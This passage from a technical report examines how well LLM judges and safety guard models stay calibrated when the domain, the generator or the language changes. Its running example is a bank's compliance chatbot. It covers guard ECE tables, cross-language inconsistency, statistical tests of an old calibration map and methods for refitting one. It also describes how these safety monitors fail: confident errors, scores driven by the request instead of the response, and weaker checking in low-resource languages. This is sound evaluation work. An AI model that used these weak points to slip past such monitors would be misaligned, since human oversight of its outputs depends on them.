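The direction matters because a cut-off that is too loose lets through too many errors and is harder to notice than one that is too strict. A strict cut-off sends extra cases to people, which wastes reviewers' time but still meets the error target. With MT-Bench's cut-off, Qwen2.5-32B decided 67% of RewardBench when it could safely have decided 98%. With RewardBench's cut-off, it accepted 98.2% of verdicts on RewardBench and 98.0% on MT-Bench, so an operator who monitored only the acceptance rate would have seen nothing unusual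 while the error rate doubled.

This is conditional shift in terms of the score, because the judge's confidence didn't reflect the greater difficulty of the questions. Results for Qwen2.5-14B on five benchmarks suggest the same pattern. When Badshah and colleagues took its raw confidence from a single order, its accuracy was 85.0% on RewardBench and 60.0% on JudgeBench, a deliberately hard set, and its ECE was 14.0% and 36.7%. If the judge was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on RewardBench and 97% on JudgeBench, so confidence fell by only about 2 points while accuracy fell by 25. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety, the ECE was 26.1%.

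An operator who labels the clear cases first, because they are quick, calibrates the judge on easy cases and may then trust it too much on harder ones. It would be safer to calibrate on the hardest domain the judge will face and accept some unnecessary reviews in the others, at least until there are labels for each domain.

### Current guard models on unfamiliar benchmarks

The evidence so far concerns correctness and preferences, but *Safety Reconstructed* looked at safety. It measured the raw calibration of 13 guard models on seven benchmarks that its authors kept out of their own training data. Three of the benchmarks contain responses, and four contain only user prompts. One of those four, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table gives the ECE of six guards on five of the benchmarks, and their average ECE over all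 seven.

| Guard model | PKU-SafeRLHF (responses) | BeaverTails (responses) | XSTest-Response (responses) | OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | PHTest (harmless prompts) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 11.2% | 27.1% | 3.4% | 15.5% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.0% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 20.6% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
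| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.4% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 4.3% | 12.7% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.8% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 8.8% |

LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, has the lowest average. Unlike the others, it estimates how well the text fits each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then compares the two estimates.

The guards' average ECEs are close, but each guard's ECE varies widely between benchmarks. Qwen3Guard's ranges from 3.2% to 26.9%, and a smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian has an ECE of 3.3% on XSTest-Response and 65.4% on PHTest. The ranking of the guards also changes between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 is far better calibrated than Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation but far worse on BeaverTails, so the average is a poor guide to which of them will suit a new domain.

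Part of the variation may come from the labels. Each benchmark defines harmful content differently, and *Safety Reconstructed* converts all their labels to "safe" or "unsafe". A guard that has learned one definition will look miscalibrated under another. A compliance judge can face the same problem, because a new domain often has its own rules. For example, an answer that is acceptable for savings accounts might break the rule for mortgages.

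The requests are another likely cause. The 2024 experiments with blank responses showed that Llama-Guard partly judges the request, and a newer test suggests that some guards still do this. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the average probability of "unsafe" was 0.39 higher for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 higher for WildGuard and 0.21 higher for Llama Guard 3. For ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses, the rise was at most 0.02. If the bank opens its chatbot to a domain where customers ask riskier questions, some guards' scores will go up even if the answers are as compliant as before.

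A rule that sends doubtful cases to people will miss a guard's confident errors, and ECE doesn't show how often those occur. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore also measured the share of examples that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share was substantially higher for Qwen3Guard than for LLaDA-Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was the best of the guards at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones.

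The log loss results are similar. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a guard gave to the correct label, so an error made with 99.9% confidence scores 6.9, ten times as much as an answer of 0.5. Twelve of the guards averaged between 0.33 and 0.64, and always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.69. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69, although its Brier score was unremarkable. Such a gap between the two measures usually means that a small number of near-certain verdicts were wrong.

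### The same text in different languages

Researchers isolate the effect of language by using parallel text, which has the same content in every language. If the translations are good, any difference in verdicts between languages must come from the judge.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation, in 25 languages altogether. In every case the judge assessed the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

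$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each verdict is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was about 0.3.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts should be the same. On question answering, GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the answers correct and had a kappa of only 0.14. Those figures imply that its verdicts in two languages agreed about 96% of the time, when chance alone would have given 95%. On summaries, GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but accepted only 66% of the references. By the same calculation, its verdicts agreed about 79% of the time, so it changed its verdict more often than GPT-3.5 did despite its much higher kappa.

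A newer study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), avoids this problem by pairing each multiple-choice question with one right and one wrong answer. Judges assessed whether the answers were correct in 23 languages. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, chance agreement is close to one half and kappa is easier to interpret.

| Judge | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict as in English |
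|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% |

Current judges are probably more consistent than those of 2025, but the rise in kappa from 0.3 to as much as 0.95 overstates the improvement because the tasks and the mix of right and wrong answers also changed.

Both studies find that consistency falls in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Fu and Liu found a kappa of 0.002 between one judge's verdicts on mathematics answers in English and Telugu. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for 77.5% of answers in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian, which is also classed as low-resource in the benchmark, so the category is only a rough guide to consistency.

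Judges also differ in the kind of errors they make in low-resource languages. There, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, and only 1.4% changed the other way. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev now accepted, which made up 8.25% of all verdicts. Since half the answers were wrong, that is about one wrong answer in six. For GPT-6.1, the figure was 1.03% of all verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers. If compliance judges behave in the same way, a judge like Jev would miss more violations in Yoruba, while one like Qwen would block more harmless text, so an operator couldn't correct both with the same adjustment for low-resource languages.

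### Size, multilingual training and the language of the prompt

Larger judges haven't reliably been more consistent. Fu and Liu compared versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found no steady trend. On translations, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya-Expanse, trained specifically for multilingual use, had no clear advantage either, and did worst on mathematics. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade helped a little, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on question answering. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-6.1 was both the best judge at checking answers and the most consistent. Ability at the task seems to matter more than size or multilingual training.

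Training judges directly for consistency looks more promising. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) trains judges to give the same verdict on equivalent text in different languages, and reports gains in both consistency and accuracy for several model families. Taking a majority vote across languages was unstable and, on two benchmarks, did substantially worse than the untrained judge.

The language of the judge's instructions can matter as well as the language of the text. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), six judges scored the results of 55 software tasks from 0 to 100, with prompts in eight languages. On average, GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's with English prompts but 11 points lower with Spanish ones. A map fitted on either judge's English scores could hardly have worked in Spanish. Translating the instructions isn't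 always so disruptive. Jev's accuracy at checking answers was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. But the bank has little reason to take the risk, because it can keep its instructions in English when it launches in Spanish, so that only the text changes.

### Safety verdicts in six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* is the study closest to the bank's situation. It translated 356 requests and responses from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Most concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the rest concerned violence and other explicit harm. Six judges then decided whether each response was safe. The study had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

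On the regulated topics, Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. This is because Command-A rated almost everything safe, while Haiku rated most of the English responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. A judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent across languages but useless for checking compliance, so high agreement is only reassuring if the judge also flags a reasonable number of outputs.

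Verdicts were generally more reliable on explicit harm than on the regulated topics. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched 94.7% of the time on explicit harm, with an alpha of 0.80, compared with 87.3% and 0.46 on the regulated topics. So a bank can't assume that a judge that is consistent across several languages on violent content will also be consistent on investment advice.

### Inconsistency is not miscalibration

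None of these studies shows how well a judge's probabilities carry over to another language. A judge can be inconsistent across languages and still be calibrated in each one. Suppose it scores a violation 0.95 in English but 0.6 in Yoruba translation, because it is less accurate in Yoruba. If 60% of the Yoruba outputs with that score are violations, the 0.6 is calibrated. Conversely, a judge that scores a set of outputs 0.9 in every language is consistent, but if only 60% of them are violations, it is miscalibrated in every language.

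If a judge gave every translation of a text the same score, a calibration map fitted in English would work equally well on the translations, because the scores and labels would both be unchanged. But most of these studies compare only verdicts, and a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the verdict. Real customers also don't send translations of each other's questions, so Spanish traffic may have different topics and a different base rate.

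The changes in Jev's verdicts mean that its accuracy was about 9 points lower in low-resource languages than in English. If its average confidence stayed the same, a calibration map that was accurate in English would be overconfident by about 9 points in those languages. Liu, Fan and Fu found that Jev's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, but they didn't report calibration error by language.

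No published study seems to have measured how a safety or policy judge's calibration changes across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Indian languages, has a section on "moderation calibration", but it compares F1 scores for user messages and model responses. The nearest evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than judge responses. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports calibration by language on multiple-choice questions. One model's ECE was 24% in English, 22% in French, 31% in Swahili and 44% in Yoruba. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o worded an answer with strong confidence, the answer was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Both results suggest that confidence falls less than accuracy, as happened with the preference judges on harder benchmarks.

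Researchers rarely collect the labels needed to check whether a judge's calibration still holds. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found 650 that mention language-model judges, of which only 33 use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. It warns that these settings often lack adequate human validation. Comparing several judges with each other can't replace that validation. Mahmood and colleagues point out that if every judge scores Swahili text 5 points too low, the comparison won't reveal the error.

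## Testing whether an old calibration still holds

The bank can't tell from the scores alone whether its old calibration map still works, because two chatbots can get identical scores and break the rule at different rates. It has to label some of the new chatbot's answers. A few dozen labels can expose a large error, but showing that the map is accurate takes far more.

### Collecting the labels

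The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the new generator produces in real use.
2. Have people label them without seeing the judge's scores.
3. Score the same outputs with the judge, using the same prompt and model version as before, and convert the scores with the old map.
4. Compare the predictions with the labels, first over the whole sample and then within ranges of scores.

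The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. The bank's reviewers probably label the flagged answers anyway, but reusing only those labels would miss violations that got low scores.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes audits that select some outputs more often than others and weight each label by the inverse of the output's selection probability. The label on an output selected with probability 0.1 therefore counts ten times. The estimated rate is unbiased as long as the evaluator sets the probabilities and none of them is zero.

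Unequal sampling is useful when violations are rare. At a base rate of 2%, more than a third of random samples of 50 answers contain no violations. The bank could instead label every answer that scores above 0.5 and one in twenty of the rest. In less extreme cases, the gain may be small. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, giving every output the same chance of being labeled increased the variance by only about 8% over the best possible allocation.

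Hiding the scores matters because people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The workers often took the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels and raised the models' measured performance. The suggestions didn't save the workers time. The task was subjective and people often disagreed on it, but deciding whether a remark counts as investment advice can be subjective too. If the bank's labellers saw the judge's scores, the old map would probably look better than it is.

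### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn the overall comparison into a statistical test. A residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the map's prediction. If the map predicts 0.3, a violation has a residual of 0.7 and a compliant output has one of −0.3. With $n$ labelled outputs, labels $y_i$, raw scores $s_i$ and the old map $g$, the mean residual is

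$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - g(s_i)\bigr)$$

A one-sample t-test then checks whether the mean residual $\bar{r}$ is further from zero than chance would explain. Landesberg and Narayan recommend roughly 50 to 200 labels for each new generator. On average, $\bar{r}$ equals the true violation rate minus the rate the bank would report by averaging its calibrated scores, so the test also measures the error in that rate.

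Suppose the bank labels 50 of the new chatbot's answers. The old map predicts 15 violations among them, but the labellers find only 9, so the mean residual is (9 − 15)/50 = −0.12. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√50, or about 0.057, and the 95% interval is

$$-0.12 \pm 2.01 \times 0.057 \approx (-0.23,\ -0.01)$$

The interval excludes zero, so the old map overstates violations on the new chatbot, by anything from 1 to 23 percentage points.

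This result is only just significant, with a p-value of about 4%. If the bank were testing four generators at once, it would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which Landesberg and Narayan use, divides the usual 5% by the number of tests, giving 1.25%. The map would pass at that threshold.

The interval also leaves out the error in the old map, which the bank fitted on a limited number of labels. Landesberg and Narayan account for this error by refitting the map several times, each time without some of the source labels, and adding the resulting variation to the interval. By a rough calculation, if the bank had fitted its map on 200 labels with a similar spread, the interval would widen to about −0.25 to 0.01, which includes zero.

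An ordinary confidence interval becomes unreliable if the bank checks it repeatedly, for example by labelling a few more answers after a borderline result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recomputed a 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. The bank should either fix the number of labels in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

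With more labels, the test can detect smaller errors. With a standard deviation of 0.4, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 16 percentage points, and 200 labels give the same chance for an error of 8 points.

### Cases in which the old map failed

Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on two tasks, neither of which was rule compliance. The first used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-nano, the judge, rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers used answers from Llama 3.3 70B to fit a map that predicts GPT-5's ratings from the judge's ratings. GPT-5's ratings took the place of human labels.

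The second task used 257 programming problems, with unit tests to check whether the code worked. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each program would pass, and the researchers fitted the map on programs written by GPT-4o.

| Task | New generator | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Llama 3.3 70B, new random seed | Passed |
| Answer quality | Llama 3.3 70B, different system prompt | Passed |
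| Answer quality | Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Answer quality | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead | Failed, mean residual −0.31 |
| Code | GPT-4o, expert prompt | Passed |
| Code | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | Passed |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | Failed, mean residual −0.065 |
| Code | Deliberately buggy programs | Failed, mean residual −0.280 |

The pass for Llama 3.1 405B is encouraging, because moving to a larger model is a common upgrade. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and used the same rating prompt, so any bias they share would not appear as an error. The misleading generator was also an easy case, since most operators would notice it without a statistical test.

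The code results are more informative because the labels don't depend on a model's opinion. GPT-4o-mini's programs passed 80.9% of the time. The mean residual of −0.065 implies that the map predicted about 87%, the pass rate of the old generator, GPT-4o. Only 56% of the buggy programs passed, but the map still predicted about 84%, close to GPT-4o's pass rate.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure on GPT-4o-mini to the judge favouring its own programs, but a simpler explanation may be that the judge could hardly tell working programs from broken ones. They report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for its verdicts on code. A map fitted to such a judge will predict something close to the old base rate for any generator, with or without favouritism.

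The test would detect an error of 6.5 points about one time in five with 50 labels, and about two times in three with 200 labels.

### Why a pass proves little

A map can pass the mean-residual test and still be badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an extreme example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge scores half of the outputs 1/4 and the other half 3/4. The table restates this example in terms of violations instead of correct answers.

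| Raw score | Violations in the source | Violations in target A | Violations in target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 3/4 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All outputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The scores are calibrated in the source, so the map leaves them unchanged. They are also calibrated in target A, where the calibration error is 0. In target B, every prediction is off by one half, so the calibration error is 1/2. Because the source and both targets have the same scores and the same base rate, the mean residual is zero in both targets. The overall test would therefore not reject the map in target B, however many labels were collected.

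A real generator is unlikely to reverse a judge's ranking completely, but less severe failures are plausible. For example, if the judge could no longer distinguish violations from other outputs, half the outputs at each score might be violations. The mean residual would still be zero, but the calibration error would be 1/4.

Comparing predictions with labels within each score range exposes such errors. In target B, the mean residual is +0.5 among outputs that score 1/4 and −0.5 among those that score 3/4. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the outputs into ten equal groups by score. This takes many more labels, since a sample of 50 leaves only five in each group. For comparison, the software package in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports no statistics on fewer than 15 human labels.

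The bank could use three ranges instead, split at the thresholds where it passes or blocks an answer. With 17 labels in each, the interval for a range would still be about ±0.2. A simple random sample would also put most labels in the lowest range, because most answers are compliant. The bank would do better to draw, say, 100 answers from each range and weight each range by its share of all answers when computing the overall mean.

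The calibration can be checked without labels by counting how many new scores fall outside the range of scores in the source sample, where the map has no data. Landesberg and Narayan flag the calibration if more than 5% do. On the code task, 31% of the buggy programs scored below the 10th percentile of GPT-4o's programs, where there were few examples for fitting the map.

Score ranges can also hide differences between kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. If the bank's answers vary as much in length, the bank should also compare the residuals of short and long answers.

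The other reason to distrust a pass is that the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. For judges that give only a yes or no, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends measuring Youden's J separately for each generator and computing an interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero is reassuring only if it is also narrow. The paper tested Mistral Large as a judge of exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the interval for the difference, −0.46 to −0.13, excluded zero. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02. The mathematics result passes because its interval includes zero, but the interval is wide enough that the judge may still be much worse on Gemma's answers.

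### Shortcuts: agreement and accuracy gaps

A judge that agrees closely with people can still give biased scores, because its few disagreements can all be in the same direction. Many researchers nonetheless report a judge's agreement with people and then treat its scores as reliable. Arawjo ran statistical tests on raw judge scores in simulations and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

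Another shortcut is to compare accuracy on the source and the target, which in Afrin and Shihab's audit means the share of the generator's answers that were correct. For a compliance judge, the equivalent is the share of answers that break the rule, so the accuracy gap is a difference in base rates. The old calibration map is assumed to be safe to reuse if this gap is small and suspect if it is large.

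The gap does say something about calibration error. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the base rates in the source and the target, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ the map's average predictions there. Since calibration error averages absolute gaps, it can't be smaller than the gap between the base rate and the average prediction:

$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \mu_t|$$

If the map was right on average in the source, so that $\pi_s = \mu_s$, it follows that

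$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s|$$

For example, if the base rate falls from 20% to 5% and the average prediction falls from 20% to 12%, the calibration error is at least 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. A large accuracy gap doesn't raise this minimum if the average prediction shifts by the same amount. In the two-point example, the gap is zero for both targets, so it doesn't distinguish them.

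The second inequality is never stronger than the first and can be much weaker. If the average prediction had risen from 20% to 25% while the base rate fell to 5%, the accuracy gap would establish an error of at least 10 points, while the first inequality would establish at least 20. Estimating the gap requires target labels anyway, and with those the bank can compute the mean residual directly.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the gap roughly predicts the effect of reusing a calibration, using the 448 transfers between domains for their eight small judges. They correlated the gap with the change in Brier score when a Platt map fitted on one domain replaced the raw scores on another. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and on answers from the second generator it was 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.34). Even if the true correlation were 0.25, the gap would explain only about 6% of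 the variation in the Brier score change.

An operator who tries this on its own data could easily overestimate how well the gap predicts the outcome. When Afrin and Shihab let the two share labels, the correlation rose to 0.44.

Some evidence does support using the gap as a predictor. For the four newer open judges, a larger gap went with a worse result after adjusting for other measures, and the interval excluded zero. Each gap was also estimated from just 16 source labels and 16 target labels, which can put its standard error near 0.18, so a more precisely measured gap might predict better.

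The judge's raw Brier score on the same 16 target labels was more useful. With the other measures held constant, a raw score 0.1 worse was associated with a Brier score about 0.027 worse for the calibrated predictions on the rest of the domain (95% interval 0.008 to 0.043). The figure for the second generator was nearly the same, at 0.024. This is expected, since a judge that does badly on 16 questions tends to do badly on similar ones. An operator with those labels learns more by measuring the judge's error than by comparing base rates.

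### A certificate of failure and its cost

A t-test relies on an approximation that can be poor in small samples, especially when violations are rare. Afrin and Shihab therefore offer a stricter alternative, a lower bound on calibration error that holds with a chosen probability at any sample size. It subtracts safety margins from the estimated accuracy-gap bound:

$$L = |\hat{\pi}_t - \hat{\pi}_s| - |\hat{\mu}_t - \hat{\mu}_s| - |\hat{\pi}_s - \hat{\mu}_s| - 4\epsilon_s - 2\epsilon_t$$

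The hats mark estimates from labelled samples, and the third term allows for a map that was already wrong on average in the source. A negative $L$ counts as zero. Each margin depends on the number of labels $n$ in that domain, the number of maps under test $K$ and the permitted chance of error $\delta$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

If $L$ exceeds the largest calibration error that the operator will tolerate, the certificate rejects the map. A map that isn't rejected may still be bad, because the certificate can't prove that a map is good.

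Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 1,266 labels in each domain, with six maps and a 5% chance of error. The formula subtracts six such margins, or 0.30 in total, so with a tolerance of 0.10 the certificate still can't reject a map unless the accuracy gap exceeds 40 percentage points. With 16 labels in each domain, the formula subtracts about 2.7 from a quantity that can't exceed 1, so the certificate rejected nothing in the real audit.

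Afrin and Shihab tried larger samples on synthetic populations built from their records, where they knew the true calibration error. They counted a transfer as harmful if that error was above 0.10.

| Labels in each domain | Harmful transfers detected |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0% |
| 128 | 0% |
| 512 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 12.8% |

The bound was never wrong in these simulations, although it is designed to allow errors 5% of the time, which suggests that it is more cautious than necessary. Part of this caution comes from using the accuracy gap as an intermediate step. Applying the same margins directly to the mean residual would subtract only $2\epsilon_t$, or about 0.11 with 1,024 target labels, and would require no source labels. The t-test in the bank's example had a margin of that size with 50 labels because it used the observed spread of the residuals and relied on an approximation.

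Afrin and Shihab advise using labels to fit a new calibration map unless labels are plentiful and the operator needs a formal guarantee. In their audit, 16 labels were useless for the certificate but enough to fit a helpful new map.

Refitting without testing first is harder to justify when the bank can use the mean-residual test, which needs far fewer labels. If the bank fitted its old map on 2,000 labels and can now afford only 100, it makes sense to test the old map first, because a replacement fitted on 100 labels could be less accurate. With only 20 labels, the test would reliably detect only errors of about 25 percentage points or more. A pass would be weak evidence that the old map still holds, so the bank should use the labels to refit. It should also refit if it already has good reason to expect a shift, for example because its lawyers have changed the rule.

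## Refitting the calibration map with new labels

If the old map has failed, the bank can fit a new one on labelled answers from the new chatbot. With few labels, a very simple type of map can do better than a flexible one, even if the simple one can't represent the change.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on the log-odds of the raw score $s$:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

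For a judge that compares "yes" with "no", the log-odds of the score are $z_{yes} - z_{no}$. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number $T$, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

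A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

For a raw score of 0.95, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.47, which gives a probability of 0.81. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1 also halves the log-odds but then subtracts 1, which gives log-odds of 0.47 and a probability of 0.62.

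| Raw score | Temperature 2 | Platt, slope 0.5 and intercept −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Fitting either map takes four steps:

1. Score the labelled outputs with the judge, and move any score of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards, because its log-odds would be infinite. Afrin and Shihab use limits of 0.000001 and 0.999999.
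2. For a candidate temperature, or a candidate slope and intercept, compute the average log loss of the map's predictions.
3. Search for the values with the lowest average. For Platt scaling this is logistic regression with a single input, which any statistics package can do.
4. Check the map on labels that played no part in the fit.

The bank can't use the mean-residual test for the last step on the same labels it used to fit the map. Logistic regression sets the intercept so that the average prediction equals the observed share of violations, so the mean residual on those labels is zero however bad the map is.

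### Temperature can't follow the base rate

Under label shift, the odds of a violation change by the same factor at every score. If the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, the overall odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, a factor of 4/19, or about 0.21. This is equivalent to subtracting 1.56 from the log-odds. If the scores were calibrated at the old base rate, a Platt map with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.56 makes this correction, changing a score of 0.5 to 0.17. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and keeps every higher score above 0.5.

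Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if every score is above 0.5 but the event happens less than half the time, the ECE after temperature scaling is always greater than 0.5 minus the event's frequency. In the experiments, eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in their own answers, so the results concern self-assessment, not judging. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions, and its ECE was 0.687. The best temperature reduced this to 0.262, just above the lower bound of 0.245, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the temperature search ended at the maximum allowed value of 100.

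Safety judges can have the same problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. With the same error rates on data where 5% of items are harmful, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. But the model flags an item when its score is above 0.5, and temperature scaling would leave every flagged item with a probability of at least 0.5.

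The even mix of violations and compliant answers in many safety benchmarks also biases Platt scaling. An intercept fitted where half the items are violations is too high by 2.94 where 5% are, even if nothing else has changed. The bank should therefore not fit the map on equal numbers of violations and compliant answers unless it corrects the intercept afterwards. Drawing extra answers from the higher score ranges does less harm. The chance of a violation at a given score doesn't depend on how many answers with that score the bank draws, so a Platt map of roughly the right shape needs no weights. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its selection probability is still safer, especially for temperature scaling, which will rarely have exactly the right shape.

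### Platt scaling can go badly wrong on few labels

The intercept makes Platt scaling more flexible, but it is hard to estimate when violations are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample of 16 answers contains no violations 44% of the time. The log loss then keeps falling as the intercept goes towards minus infinity, which pushes the predicted probability of a violation towards 0 for every answer. If the sample does contain violations and they all score higher than the compliant answers, the log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. In both cases, software will usually stop at some limit and return a map anyway.

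*DIAL* (2026) reports the same difficulty for judges that predict which answer people prefer. When there were few human labels, a model fitted to them alone often had no finite solution. *DIAL* therefore anchors the fit to the consensus of up to 21 language-model judges and lets the human labels adjust it. This worked well with few human labels when the judges supplied plenty of data. When the judges supplied less, letting the human labels update the consensus became more useful. The anchor helps only if the judges' shared errors are small, and a group of judges that all misread the bank's rule would give the fit a bad starting point.

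A finite solution can still be imprecise. At a base rate of 5%, 200 labels include about ten violations. By a rough calculation, sampling error in the intercept could then halve or double the odds that the map assigns.

### Beta calibration and isotonic regression

Beta calibration adds a third parameter so that the correction can differ between very low and very high scores. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives it in this form:

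$$g_{a,b,c}(s) = \sigma\bigl(a \log s + b \log(1-s) + c\bigr)$$

When $s$ is near zero, $\log(1-s)$ is almost zero, so $a$ affects the output more than $b$ does, and the reverse holds when $s$ is near one. Platt scaling is the special case $b = -a$, and the map leaves scores unchanged when $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$. This form suits a judge that is reliable when it gives low scores but overconfident when it gives high ones. To limit the extra freedom, Li adds a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from the values that leave scores unchanged.

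Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula for the map, only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of violation. The usual algorithm sorts the outputs by score and merges neighbours whenever the higher-scoring one has the lower violation rate. Suppose five outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are violations. The third scores higher than the second but isn't a violation, so the algorithm merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The first gets 0, and the last two get 1.

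That example also shows how the map can overfit, since two labels were enough for it to assign a violation probability of 1 to every output above 0.8. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as able to correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. The merging also creates ties, and an operator can't place a threshold between outputs that have the same score. Shen found that, with 200 labels per task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

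### Sixteen target labels against a borrowed map

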